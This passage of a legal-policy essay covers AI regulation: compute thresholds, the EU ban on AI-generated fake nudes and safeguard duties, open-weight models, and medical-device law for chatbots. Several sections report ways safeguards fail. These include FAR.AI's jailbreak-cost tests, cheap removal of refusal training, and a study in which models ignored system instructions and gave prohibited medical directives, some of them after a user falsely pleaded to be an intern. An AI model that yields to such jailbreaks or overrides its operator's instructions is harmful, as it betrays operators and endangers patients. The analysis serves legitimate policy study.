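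New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and has since been amended to resemble California's law. It uses the same two thresholds, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, and is due to take effect in January 2027.

Adding a revenue test brings these laws closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate developers as companies. The test exempts a university or small firm that crosses the compute line. It may also exempt a new laboratory that has billions from investors but hardly any customers. This is presumably why Ball and Ramakrishnan preferred to measure spending on research.

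The federal government has controlled releases without any published threshold. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give officials access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not a licence. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this arrangement works like licensing in practice.

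A discretionary system can respond to a dangerous model whose training used too little computing to meet a fixed threshold. But a developer cannot tell in advance what will get its model held back, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike. Like Chapter V, the federal controls also do not address how a model is used. Holding a model back for a month does not affect what a clinic uses it for afterward.

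### Is compute a good enough proxy?

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. In its guidelines, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls short of the general-purpose threshold because its training took 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another model, with only 600 million parameters, passes with 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, but comparing their training compute is not enough to tell which model gives better answers.

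Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that the computing total leaves out, such as the extra computing after training that helped o1-mini. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The guidelines do not count the computing used to train the larger model, although the small one may gain much of its ability. As methods improve, developers will need less computing for the same performance, so models that would once have been among the most advanced will fall below a fixed threshold.

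The best reply is that the compute threshold only decides which developers have to examine their models more closely. A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance from figures it already has, whereas a regulator that waited for test results would learn about a dangerous model only after it existed. Ball and Ramakrishnan also identified a problem with capability tests, which is that a developer can avoid finding a capability by not looking for it. The EU's presumption can be corrected in both directions, since a developer can contest it and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary, and the guidelines mention benchmarks as a possible addition.

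Compute is defensible as a first filter for models that might help build weapons or escape control, provided the Commission uses its power to designate smaller ones. It is a much less convincing measure of danger to patients. A patient may be worse off with a small model that poses as a psychiatrist than with a far larger one that urges them to call their doctor.

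## Duties to build safeguards, and how well safeguards hold

Since 2 December 2026, the provider of an image generator breaks EU law if ordinary users can get it to produce a fake nude of a colleague, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent that. This rule applies whether or not the model's training compute makes it likely that duties under Chapter V of the AI Act apply. The provider also can't avoid the rule by consistently excluding high-risk uses in its materials, though doing so is usually enough to keep a general chatbot out of the Act's high-risk category.

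### The ban on fake intimate images

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the Act bans. The amendment that postponed the high-risk rules added two more, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The person must consent to the material being generated or altered, so agreeing to pose for a holiday photo is not consent to a fake nude based on it. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law provides a defence, for instance for police investigating a crime or testers checking that a system complies.

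Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrows the ban on intimate images. The ban does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, or nudes of people who do not exist. Brightening an existing intimate photo is also allowed, because it exposes nothing new. But the ban does cover a credible nude of a real person, even if the background is absurd.

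Under Article 5(1a), a provider may not put a system on the market if either of these is true:

- producing such material is the system's intended purpose; or
- producing it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

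Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, presents missing safeguards as a further ground for the ban, but under the regulation, missing safeguards trigger the ban only if the outcome is also foreseeable. A provider whose spreadsheet assistant cannot make pictures or sound therefore doesn't need a nudity filter.

An app that advertises undressing people in photos is banned because of its purpose. A company could still sell a tool for making sexual images of real people who consent, but under recital 12 the company should distribute the tool in a way that reliably collects and proves that consent. A general image generator has an innocent purpose, so its provider's position depends on what users can get from it. The regulation does not define "reproducible", but the word most naturally means that users can get the result repeatedly, not just once by chance.

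Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Suppose an advertising agency makes shampoo advertisements with a generator that has no filters. The generator's provider may be breaking the law, but the agency is not, even if one picture accidentally contains forbidden material. If an employee gets around good filters to make a nude of a colleague, the employee may be the one breaking the law, rather than the provider.

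How far the ban covers private individuals is less clear, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Alexandersson (2026) states in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on a Swedish digital-rights blog, that they are covered. The European Commission only partly supports this in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. It says criminal activity can't be purely personal, but some other unlawful activity can, such as a breach of data protection law. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would then be a deployer in countries where making the image is a crime, but might not be elsewhere.

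Companies that violate the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. That is more than twice the maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. A startup that builds an image app on another company's model will normally deal with a national authority instead. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used a separate law on online platforms to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Britain has made it a criminal offence to make or supply such tools, and in October 2026 the Home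 Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new offences.

### What counts as adequate

The European Union gives examples of safeguards for every stage of a system's life in recital 12. A provider can remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter what users type and what the system produces, restrict who may use it and for what, watch for abuse, and give victims a way to report it. The provider does not have to do all of these, because the measures only have to be reasonable for the particular system.

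To be adequate, however, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account misuse that the provider knows of or can reasonably foresee. A provider therefore can't defend a useless filter by saying that its competitors use the same one. It probably can't rely on its own confidence in a filter either, since "demonstrably" implies that it has test results to show.

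The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital also accepts safeguards that make it sufficiently unlikely. The difference matters for a large service, where filters that stop 99.9% of a million attempts still let through a thousand fake nudes. Such filters may be very good by industry standards, but a thousand people have still been harmed. Neither text gives an acceptable failure rate. The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban on 2 December and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so providers have had to start complying before they know how the Commission will interpret these words.

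A provider must also plan for reasonably foreseeable attempts to defeat its safeguards, unless they involve significant technical modification. When someone observes or reports a successful attempt, the provider must correct the problem as far as is reasonable for that system. The recital lists how the provider released the system, for example as open source, among the factors to consider. A company can follow up cases of misuse, change a filter overnight and close accounts when its generator runs on its own website, but not for copies that people have already downloaded. The law seems to require less after release from a company that published its generator as a download.

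### Why this is neither purpose nor capability

A company might state in its manual, contracts and advertising that nobody may use its image generator for sexual content. Under Article 5(1a), this establishes only that fake nudes are not the system's intended purpose. The generator is still banned if ordinary users can make them and the company has done nothing else to prevent this.

Recital 12 states that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, video or audio, so having that ability does not by itself violate the ban. Two companies could build products on the same model, and only the one without working safeguards would break the law. The ban applies regardless of how much computing went into training the model, so it covers a small generator made by three people as well as a famous one.

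A supervisor therefore needs evidence of what users can get the system to do and of what the provider did about it. The supervisor can test the system to see what users can get it to do, but evidence of the provider's response is mostly in the provider's own test results, abuse reports and records of fixes. Gathering all this takes more work than reading marketing material or checking a compute estimate, and the findings can change whenever someone discovers a new weakness, but the evidence is much more directly related to the harm.

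The ban closely resembles the filter requirement that Wang and colleagues suggested for image generators. It also largely avoids Howard's objection to making toolmakers answer for every misuse, because it only requires providers to take reasonable measures against a specific, well-known misuse. A company that runs filters for other purposes would struggle to argue that this is impossible.

### Safeguards against other prohibited practices

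Article 5 also bans, among other things, harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people and, with exceptions, the use of AI to infer emotions at work or in schools. These bans have applied since February 2025. They lack a detailed test for providers like the one in Article 5(1a), but the European Commission interprets them as imposing a similar duty. In its view, providers must not market systems, including general-purpose ones, that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. It expects providers to have effective and verifiable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate.

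One of its examples is a general chatbot that may manipulate and deceive its users and cause them significant harm. Before release, the provider should take measures such as safe design, technical safeguards, limits on use and clear information for users. If a chatbot that people privately use as a psychiatrist is likely to deceive lonely users into avoiding their doctors, its provider may be breaking a ban that is already in force, even though private therapy is not on the high-risk list. The ban would not apply to a chatbot that gives the wrong lithium dose without deceiving or manipulating anyone.

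The Commission expects less of providers when a prohibition depends on context they cannot see. For example, a general-purpose system might be able to recognise emotions. An employer may use that feature for medical or safety reasons, but not to detect boredom among staff. Because the provider may not know where its customers use the feature, the Commission accepts that the provider may have to rely mainly on excluding the prohibited use in its terms and explaining the limits to customers. The provider should act if it learns that a particular customer is misusing the system. It may also have to monitor for misuse, but not by watching everything its customers do.

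Excluding a use in the provider's terms thus counts for more here than it does for fake nudes. Such an exclusion does not excuse the customer, since the Commission treats an employer as a deployer engaged in a prohibited practice regardless of what the provider's terms permit. Throughout, the Commission wants each company to take the measures it is best placed to take.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the guidelines as extending Article 5 to general-purpose systems, which the article does not mention. Like the draft on high-risk systems, these guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) makes clear. Legislators wrote a duty to build safeguards for two practices in 2026, but a provider would not have a very strong argument that they therefore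 meant to leave it out for the others. This is because Article 5(1a) limits the new bans, which could otherwise cover every system able to generate the forbidden images, however good its filters. The absence of a similar limit for manipulation is no reason to think that providers have fewer duties there.

This remains mostly untested. A year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced an enforcement action under Article 5.

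### How well safeguards hold

A duty to build safeguards is useful only if safeguards can work. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

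"Held" means only that these testers did not break the models, and developers have released newer models since. Still, all four models were on offer at the same time, so the state of the technology cannot explain why two were so cheap to break. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. Recital 12 likewise measures adequacy by the state of the art. If one provider's safeguards fail for the price of a cheap phone and a competitor's do not, the weaker provider will have trouble showing that it acted reasonably.

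These results do not show whether a model will refuse to take on a professional role. FAR.AI tested whether models would help with attacks, which developers have strong reasons to prevent. Many of the same developers let their chatbots discuss medicine and law, and may have built no safeguards there to test. A model that always refuses to help with a nerve agent might still act as a psychiatrist as soon as someone asks.

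The cost of an attack is also the wrong measure for most patients, because they are not attacking anything. In Lu and colleagues' staged conversation, the model drifted even though the distressed user was not trying to defeat a safeguard. Written instructions can also weaken as a conversation goes on, as Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found for roles. A business's instruction to schedule appointments and never give medical advice could fade in the same way during a long conversation. Neither study tested the latest commercial systems, but they suggest that a provider that wants to prevent its chatbot from being used for psychiatry should test it in long, ordinary conversations with unhappy users, as well as against paid attackers.

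Even excellent safeguards at the big companies would leave other sources of harm. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in such material or associated with it, of whom 46 were women, roughly one in six of the women in the Parliament. "Associated" is a broad category that includes leftover search results for pages that may never have held an image. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Perhaps more relevant to safeguards, the researchers found "gateway" pages for 22 members, which put a link to an undressing app next to the politician's biography or portrait. Much of this trade takes place on small sites, often offshore, whose owners are unlikely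 to follow recital 12.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, users send in text or pictures but have no direct access to the safeguards. The developer can add a second model that checks every answer, and can watch for accounts that repeatedly try to get around that check. If the developer publishes the weights, these added safeguards don't necessarily go with them. The model's training to refuse requests does, but it may be inexpensive to undo.

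Downloadable models are also not far behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, compared the two on cyberattack skills. It found that the downloadable models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute did not measure how well the models' safeguards worked. But if an ability reaches downloadable models within about half a year, a closed model's safeguards keep it from determined people for only about that long. For psychiatry, the delay hardly matters, since downloadable models can already take the therapist's role in a conversation, even if they do it badly.

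The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not apply to prohibited practices, so a developer cannot avoid the ban in Article 5 by giving its image generator away. But Article 5 covers systems, not models on their own. Alexandersson points out that the ban can cover a person who modifies a general model and offers a finished system for undressing people in images, though it is not obvious that it applies in the same way to someone who distributes only the model's weights.

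If the Article 5 duties do not apply to a model without an interface, a developer could publish a capable image model that way and leave the duties to whoever adds one. That might be a company with lawyers, a hobbyist, or a person who runs the model at home and makes nothing available to others. The developer could still have duties under Chapter V, but the few that apply to open models without systemic risk would not prevent people from making fake nudes. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well as the gateway sites.

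A developer's responsibility also depends heavily on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Suppose a developer publishes a complete image generator with refusal training and a filter, and a user removes both. If this is a significant modification, the developer is not responsible for the result and may have little reason to make the safeguards hard to remove. If it isn't, the developer should have foreseen the removal, and perhaps nobody could lawfully publish a capable generator.

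The computing needed to remove a safeguard is a poor guide here, as it is under the one-third rule for modified models. The skill and effort involved would be better guides. A setting that any user can switch off is not a safeguard. Retraining a model takes some expertise, but people now share the altered versions, so other users only have to download them. Whoever publishes an altered version as a working system should answer for it.

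### Should a provider answer for a jailbreak?

In April 2026, while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the ban, the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch supported it but asked for limits on who should be liable. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued that nobody can guarantee that users will never get around a safeguard. They wanted a provider to be liable only if it had failed to implement adequate safeguards, and they did not want to ban systems whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass. They also argued that if another company builds on a model and removes its safeguards, that company should be responsible, not the model's developer. They worried particularly that developers of open-source AI might otherwise be punished for what others did with their work.

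Much of this is fair. If every successful jailbreak put the provider in breach, no general image generator could be legal. Companies with the best safeguards would be liable alongside those with none, so companies would have less reason to spend money on safeguards. The penalty is also very large for something a provider tried its best to prevent.

But a provider's failure to prevent a jailbreak is more excusable in some cases than in others. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann themselves mention that users discuss new ways around safeguards in online forums, which providers can also read. Once a method is circulating, others can use it without skill or expense, and the provider can hardly call the result unforeseeable. A jailbreak that took a specialist three weeks to find may be an excusable failure on the day it is discovered, but if it still works two months after a victim reported it, the provider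 has chosen not to fix it, or at least not to fix it quickly.

The adopted text roughly requires providers to allow for foreseeable circumvention from the start and to correct circumvention that people observe or report, but only with reasonable measures. This gives AlgorithmWatch most of what it asked for, since its brief also called for continuous review of safeguards and corrective action after misuse. The main disagreement is about how much effort a jailbreak must take before the provider is excused. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann write "considerable effort" but don't quantify it. A cost of a few hundred dollars would deter a bored teenager but not a blackmailer, and it would provide very little protection if thousands of people could copy a jailbreak that one person had paid for.

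The law also sets no deadline for repairs. Shultz and colleagues note that Britain and the United States now require platforms to remove fake intimate images within 48 hours. Changing a model safely can take longer than deleting a picture, but a provider that hosts its own system can often restrict the affected feature while it works on a fix. It would be reasonable to expect that restriction within days. For a downloadable system, the most anyone can ask of the provider may be to release a repaired version, warn the public and ask hosting sites to take down the old one.

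These duties apply before anyone is hurt. Whether a user's misuse also protects the provider when a victim sues is a separate question.

### Could the same test cover professional roles?

A similar rule for psychiatry might ban any system that foreseeably and reproducibly acts as an unlicensed psychiatrist, unless its provider has adequate safeguards. It would cover the general chatbot that a patient uses at home, which rules based on a product's stated purpose mostly miss, and providers could not avoid it by changing how they describe the product.

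Safeguards have to recognise forbidden output, which is difficult when its legality depends on the user. A filter can estimate whether a picture shows a naked person. But the same paragraph on lithium doses may be lawful information for a student and part of an unlawful medical practice for a patient who has decided to manage without a doctor, and users do not always say who they are.

Fake nudes raise a similar problem, because a picture does not show whether the person in it consented, and recital 12 also allows for medical uses such as anatomical simulations. Legislators still expect a provider whose product is meant for intimate images to collect proof of consent, and a general provider can block nearly all realistic nudes of real people without losing many customers. A company that sells a psychiatric tool to clinics could likewise check that its users are licensed. But a general chatbot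 that blocked every answer a psychiatrist might give would be useless to students, carers and many worried people who only want to know whether a side effect is dangerous. Its provider would have to measure both how often the filter lets through bad advice and how often it blocks help that some patients need.

The Commission's approach to emotion recognition may suit these uses better, since there too the provider often cannot see the context that makes a use unlawful. The provider would have to exclude the unlawful use, tell customers what the system is not fit for, and act when it learns of a particular abuse. If a chatbot company learned that a clinic was letting the chatbot diagnose patients unsupervised, it would have to act against the clinic. This is workable but weak, because the company relies on others to report abuse, and people who use a chatbot alone at home are unlikely to report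 themselves.

A stricter test could work for a few narrow outputs that are recognisable from the conversation. One is a chatbot's claim to be a licensed psychiatrist, with a degree and a registration number. Another is a chatbot's advice to a user who says they take lithium to stop at once without speaking to a doctor. A novelist may want a character who says either, so some context would still matter, but far less than for medical information in general. Providers could test for both outputs across thousands of staged conversations, and a supervisor could repeat the tests.

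A ban on false claims to be licensed would help most with the shared character, one of the four routes to an AI psychiatrist. Strangers may believe the character's invented degree, and a platform that lets anyone publish a character can easily foresee that some characters will pose as doctors. The platform could check names and descriptions before publication and remove characters that people report. The ban would help less with a private request, where the user knows they are talking to a machine, and hardly at all in the clinic, where the staff know it too. A company that markets a psychiatric assistant could comply by never claiming a licence and still sell bad treatment. Testing whether the model gives dangerous instructions, such as to stop lithium overnight, would be useful on all four routes, provided the model runs where somebody can still maintain its safeguards.

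## Medical-device rules and chatbots that give medical advice

Safeguards may stop a psychiatric assistant from giving dangerous advice, but they do not show that its treatment works. Medical-device law requires manufacturers to produce evidence about a product, often before they sell it. The law covers software only if it has a medical purpose, and a general chatbot can talk with someone about their depression for hours even though its developer never said it was for that.

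### How software becomes a device in the United States

Section 201(h)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device to include a machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Congress has excluded some software, such as programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. An app that treats insomnia is a device, but one that reminds people to go to bed on time is not. Among software that counts as a device, the FDA concentrates on functions that could endanger a patient if they went wrong.

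The federal regulation 21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. Officials can infer this intent from what those people say, from the product's design or composition, or from the circumstances in which they distribute it. Those circumstances include whether they know that customers use the product for a purpose it is neither labelled nor advertised for.

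This definition is much broader than the AI Act's, which relies on the provider's own materials. When the FDA revised the regulation, some commenters wanted it to consider only promotional claims. The FDA refused, citing court cases in the Federal Register (2021), the government's official journal. In one case, a manufacturer of latex gloves insisted that it did not intend them for medical procedures, but the court found that they were devices, partly because the only customer bought them solely for medical use. In another, a jury convicted people at a Minnesota shop who had sold synthetic drugs as incense, with labels reading "not for human consumption". In a third, a man sold balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert, and the intended use was clear without a label because his customers knew what they were buying.

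A device's design can also be evidence of its intended use. The FDA gives the example of a stent, a small tube that holds a vessel open, whose size suits a different use from the one its manufacturer states.

In most of these cases, the product had one obvious use, which the seller was hiding. A chatbot that can discuss depression can also plan a holiday, and its developer may sincerely not be selling it for either purpose. Its ability to give medical advice is therefore weaker evidence of intent than a stent's diameter. How people use the chatbot, and what its developer does to encourage that use, could be stronger evidence.

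### What a manufacturer's knowledge proves

Manufacturers often know that people use their products in ways the FDA has not reviewed. If the FDA has already authorised a device, or exempted it from review, the regulation does not treat the manufacturer as intending a new use just because it knows that health care providers are using the device that way. Without this rule, a company might need a new authorisation whenever doctors found another use for its heart monitor.

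The protection does not cover products that the FDA has never authorised or exempted, or use by patients, so a developer that knows many people ask its chatbot about their symptoms can't rely on it. Lacking the protection does not make the chatbot a device, because the regulation only allows officials to weigh the developer's knowledge as evidence, along with everything else.

The regulation also requires a distributor or seller who intends a product for a different use from the manufacturer's to supply adequate labelling for that use. This resembles Article 25 of the AI Act. A startup that buys access to a general model and sells it as a treatment for depression would be responsible for that claim, even though the model's developer never made it.

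### Is ChatGPT Health a medical device?

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can use health records that the user uploads. It offers to explain medical concepts and test results and to help people prepare for appointments. OpenAI said in its announcement that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin, a student fellow, and Alex Peile, a law student, argued in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that it is a medical device regardless.

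Martin and Peile argue that one medical function can be enough to bring a product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only support a healthy lifestyle. They add that the FDA can look beyond OpenAI's marketing. People will predictably use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor about a cough or a strange mark on the skin, and OpenAI acknowledges that users routinely ask its ordinary chatbot about their health. If ChatGPT Health has no guardrails against such use, they regard this as part of its design, and therefore as evidence of what OpenAI intends.

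Martin and Peile's weakest argument is that missing guardrails show OpenAI intended a medical use. A manufacturer has to choose a stent's size, but a developer can leave a guardrail out of a general tool without intending any medical use. If the omission proved intent, a search engine might also be a medical device. Their case would be stronger if it emphasised OpenAI's deliberate choices to invite people to upload their health records and to offer to explain their results. If someone uploads a thyroid test and asks what is wrong with them, a good explanation of the result may be very hard to distinguish from a diagnosis.

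Martin and Peile also go too far in concluding that the FDA should be obliged to act. The agency says in the Federal Register that it generally considers risk when deciding whether to enforce the law, so it can choose not to act against a product that is legally a device.

The opposing reading is that a tool without medical claims falls outside device law. According to *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, regulators can exclude applications of language models that were not designed for medical purposes or meant to replace clinical judgement. The review calls this a gap and says such models are already reaching medical practice through it. This reading describes the FDA's treatment of general chatbots quite well, and it is reasonable for a chatbot that people use for all kinds of tasks. It fits ChatGPT Health less well, because OpenAI named the product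 for health and built health features into it.

### Whether disclaimers last

Developers rely on disclaimers to show that their chatbots have no medical purpose. Under the American regulation, a disclaimer is only one piece of evidence about a product's purpose. It might still protect patients if they saw it when asking for medical advice, but a sentence on a launch page is easy to miss.

Disclaimers have become rare in chatbots' answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put medical questions to successive generations of models. About a quarter of the answers from 2022 models included a medical disclaimer, compared with about 1% of those from 2025 models. The study, now a year old, does not cover the latest models. Developers may have removed the warnings because users found them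 tiresome or because the answers had improved. Even better answers still need a warning, because the chatbot hasn't examined the patient.

Developers have meanwhile kept the disclaimers in their general terms. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose models carry statements against using them for clinical decisions, but that people increasingly use them for this purpose. A company that disclaims medical use on its website has a weaker case that the disclaimer reflects its intent if it lets its chatbot give confident medical answers. Putting the warning back into every answer would strengthen that case, but it would help patients less because they would soon stop reading it.

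### The exemption for tools that advise clinicians

In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that helps professionals decide about patients. The criteria, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set them out, are that the software must:

- not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic and monitoring equipment;
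- display, analyse or print medical information;
- support a health care provider, or make recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition; and
- let the provider independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The software must meet all four. In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on how it interprets them. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the new version as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote AI innovation. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the text does not specifically mention AI. They consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment. Covington, another law firm, welcomes some clarifications in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision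 Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) but sees no fundamental shift towards deregulation, because the FDA kept many of its existing policies.

The exemption is only for tools that advise professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software meant for patients or caregivers if it meets the definition of a device. This makes sense because a psychiatrist is likely to notice an absurd dose of lithium and a patient may not. But a company that sells psychiatrists a reference tool has to design it so that they can check its reasoning. The developer of a general chatbot has no such duty when the chatbot gives a patient the same answer, because the developer does not need the exemption as long as its product has no medical purpose.

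The same is true of the clinic whose staff ask a general assistant for diagnoses. If the vendor had sold the assistant as decision support, it would have had to let the staff review the basis for each recommendation. This condition is hard for a language model to meet because it can write a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Because the vendor sold the product as an office assistant, nobody has to check whether it could meet the condition.

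### Can instructions keep a model within the exemption?

A hospital might hope to stay within the exemption by telling a model what it may not do. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this approach with GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it must therefore support professionals without directing them. They specifically warned it against giving a diagnosis or treatment directive in an emergency.

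They then asked for advice about preventive care, and after that about an emergency. The five emergencies were a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and, for psychiatry, an opioid overdose. They ran each scenario five times, for a total of 25 emergency responses per model. On preventive care, both models' final answers followed the rules. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's gave specific diagnoses or treatments that the instruction had prohibited.

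A longer instruction with 48 examples from FDA guidance left the overall rates unchanged. A simple jailbreak, in which the user pleaded that they were only an intern and did not know what to do, produced device-like output in 80% of GPT-4's responses after the short instruction and 68% after the long one. For Llama-3, the figures were 36% and 76%. GPT-4 had already broken the rules by giving medical directives every time without the plea.

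Weissman and colleagues classified the models' output, but the law classifies products by their intended use, and the researchers acknowledge that neither developer offered its model for this task. Emergencies are also the hardest case. The FDA's guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as a device because users have no time to review the advice, so a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have withheld treatment advice from a doctor whose patient was in cardiac arrest. The researchers also note that advice to give naloxone for an overdose is device-like under the criteria, even though ordinary bystanders give the drug.

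They judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own examples. In these, Llama-3 recommended aspirin for the allergic reaction, the stroke and the overdose. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can be dangerous in a stroke caused by bleeding.

The models date from May and October 2024, and their successors are far more capable. Better models may follow such an instruction more reliably, but they may also be more likely to give a diagnosis, since they are more often right. The test also covers only part of what a psychiatric assistant would face, because each scenario was a few messages long, and models can follow instructions less closely in longer conversations.

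### The European Union's reliance on the manufacturer's purpose

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. Under its recitals, general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in health care. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach under the earlier law in *Brain Products* (2012). The case concerned equipment that recorded electrical activity in the human brain, which the company selling it said was not for medical use. The court held that the equipment was a medical device only if its manufacturer intended it for a medical purpose. An American court gave much less weight to the manufacturer's statement in a case about latex gloves.

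The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the national authorities, revised its guidance on software in June 2025. Under the guidance, software counts as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose of its own and does more with data than store it, transmit it or run a simple search. A chatbot that interprets a patient's symptoms meets the second condition, so whether a general chatbot counts depends on whether it has a medical purpose.

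Once software counts as a device, Rule 11 of the regulation determines its risk class and therefore how much outside scrutiny it gets. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An assistant that its manufacturer sells for treating severe depression could arguably be class III, because bad advice might contribute to a suicide. An outside body must assess any product in class IIa or above, and this requirement also makes the product high-risk under the AI Act.

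*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* examines providers who fine-tune a general-purpose model for a medical task and then have to support claims about its safety. Medical-device regulation requires them to define, estimate, reduce and monitor the risks, and the paper argues that the model's general capabilities conflict with this established approach. The maker of a blood pressure monitor can list most of the ways it might fail, but the maker of a psychiatric assistant also has to consider what happens when a patient asks it about chest pain, a divorce or a cousin's medication.

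### Britain's workshop on intended purpose

In 2023, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said that a general language model was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims for it, but that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably would be. This followed from British law, under which, as in the EU, a product's status depends on the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material.

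Three years later, many of the specialists at a workshop held by the agency wanted to go further. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, published in June 2026, describes their discussion that February. The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the agency works through regulatory problems with real products. Delegates from companies, clinical practice, universities, regulators and patient groups considered two products built on language models and tried to decide when each would become a device, or a device of a higher class. The report records the delegates' views, which the MHRA has not adopted as policy.

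One product was Nu, an AI health coach that the digital clinic Numan offers as a wellness tool. Numan planned to let Nu explain users' blood test results. The delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary once it began interpreting an individual's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. ChatGPT Health also explains users' own test results, so the same reasoning would put it near the boundary.

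The other product, TORTUS, listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. Its manufacturer had declared it a device in the lowest risk class. The delegates had to consider when taking notes becomes supporting a diagnosis. They also identified a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians may check the notes less carefully as the notes become more accurate, so that checking provides less protection.

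The delegates found it difficult to distinguish medical from non-medical advice by its wording. Verbs such as "diagnose", "screen" and "prescribe" suggest a medical purpose, but context can change the meaning of almost anything. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but they thought it might be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication. They were also unsure whether telling someone they are anaemic is a diagnosis if telling them they have low iron is not.

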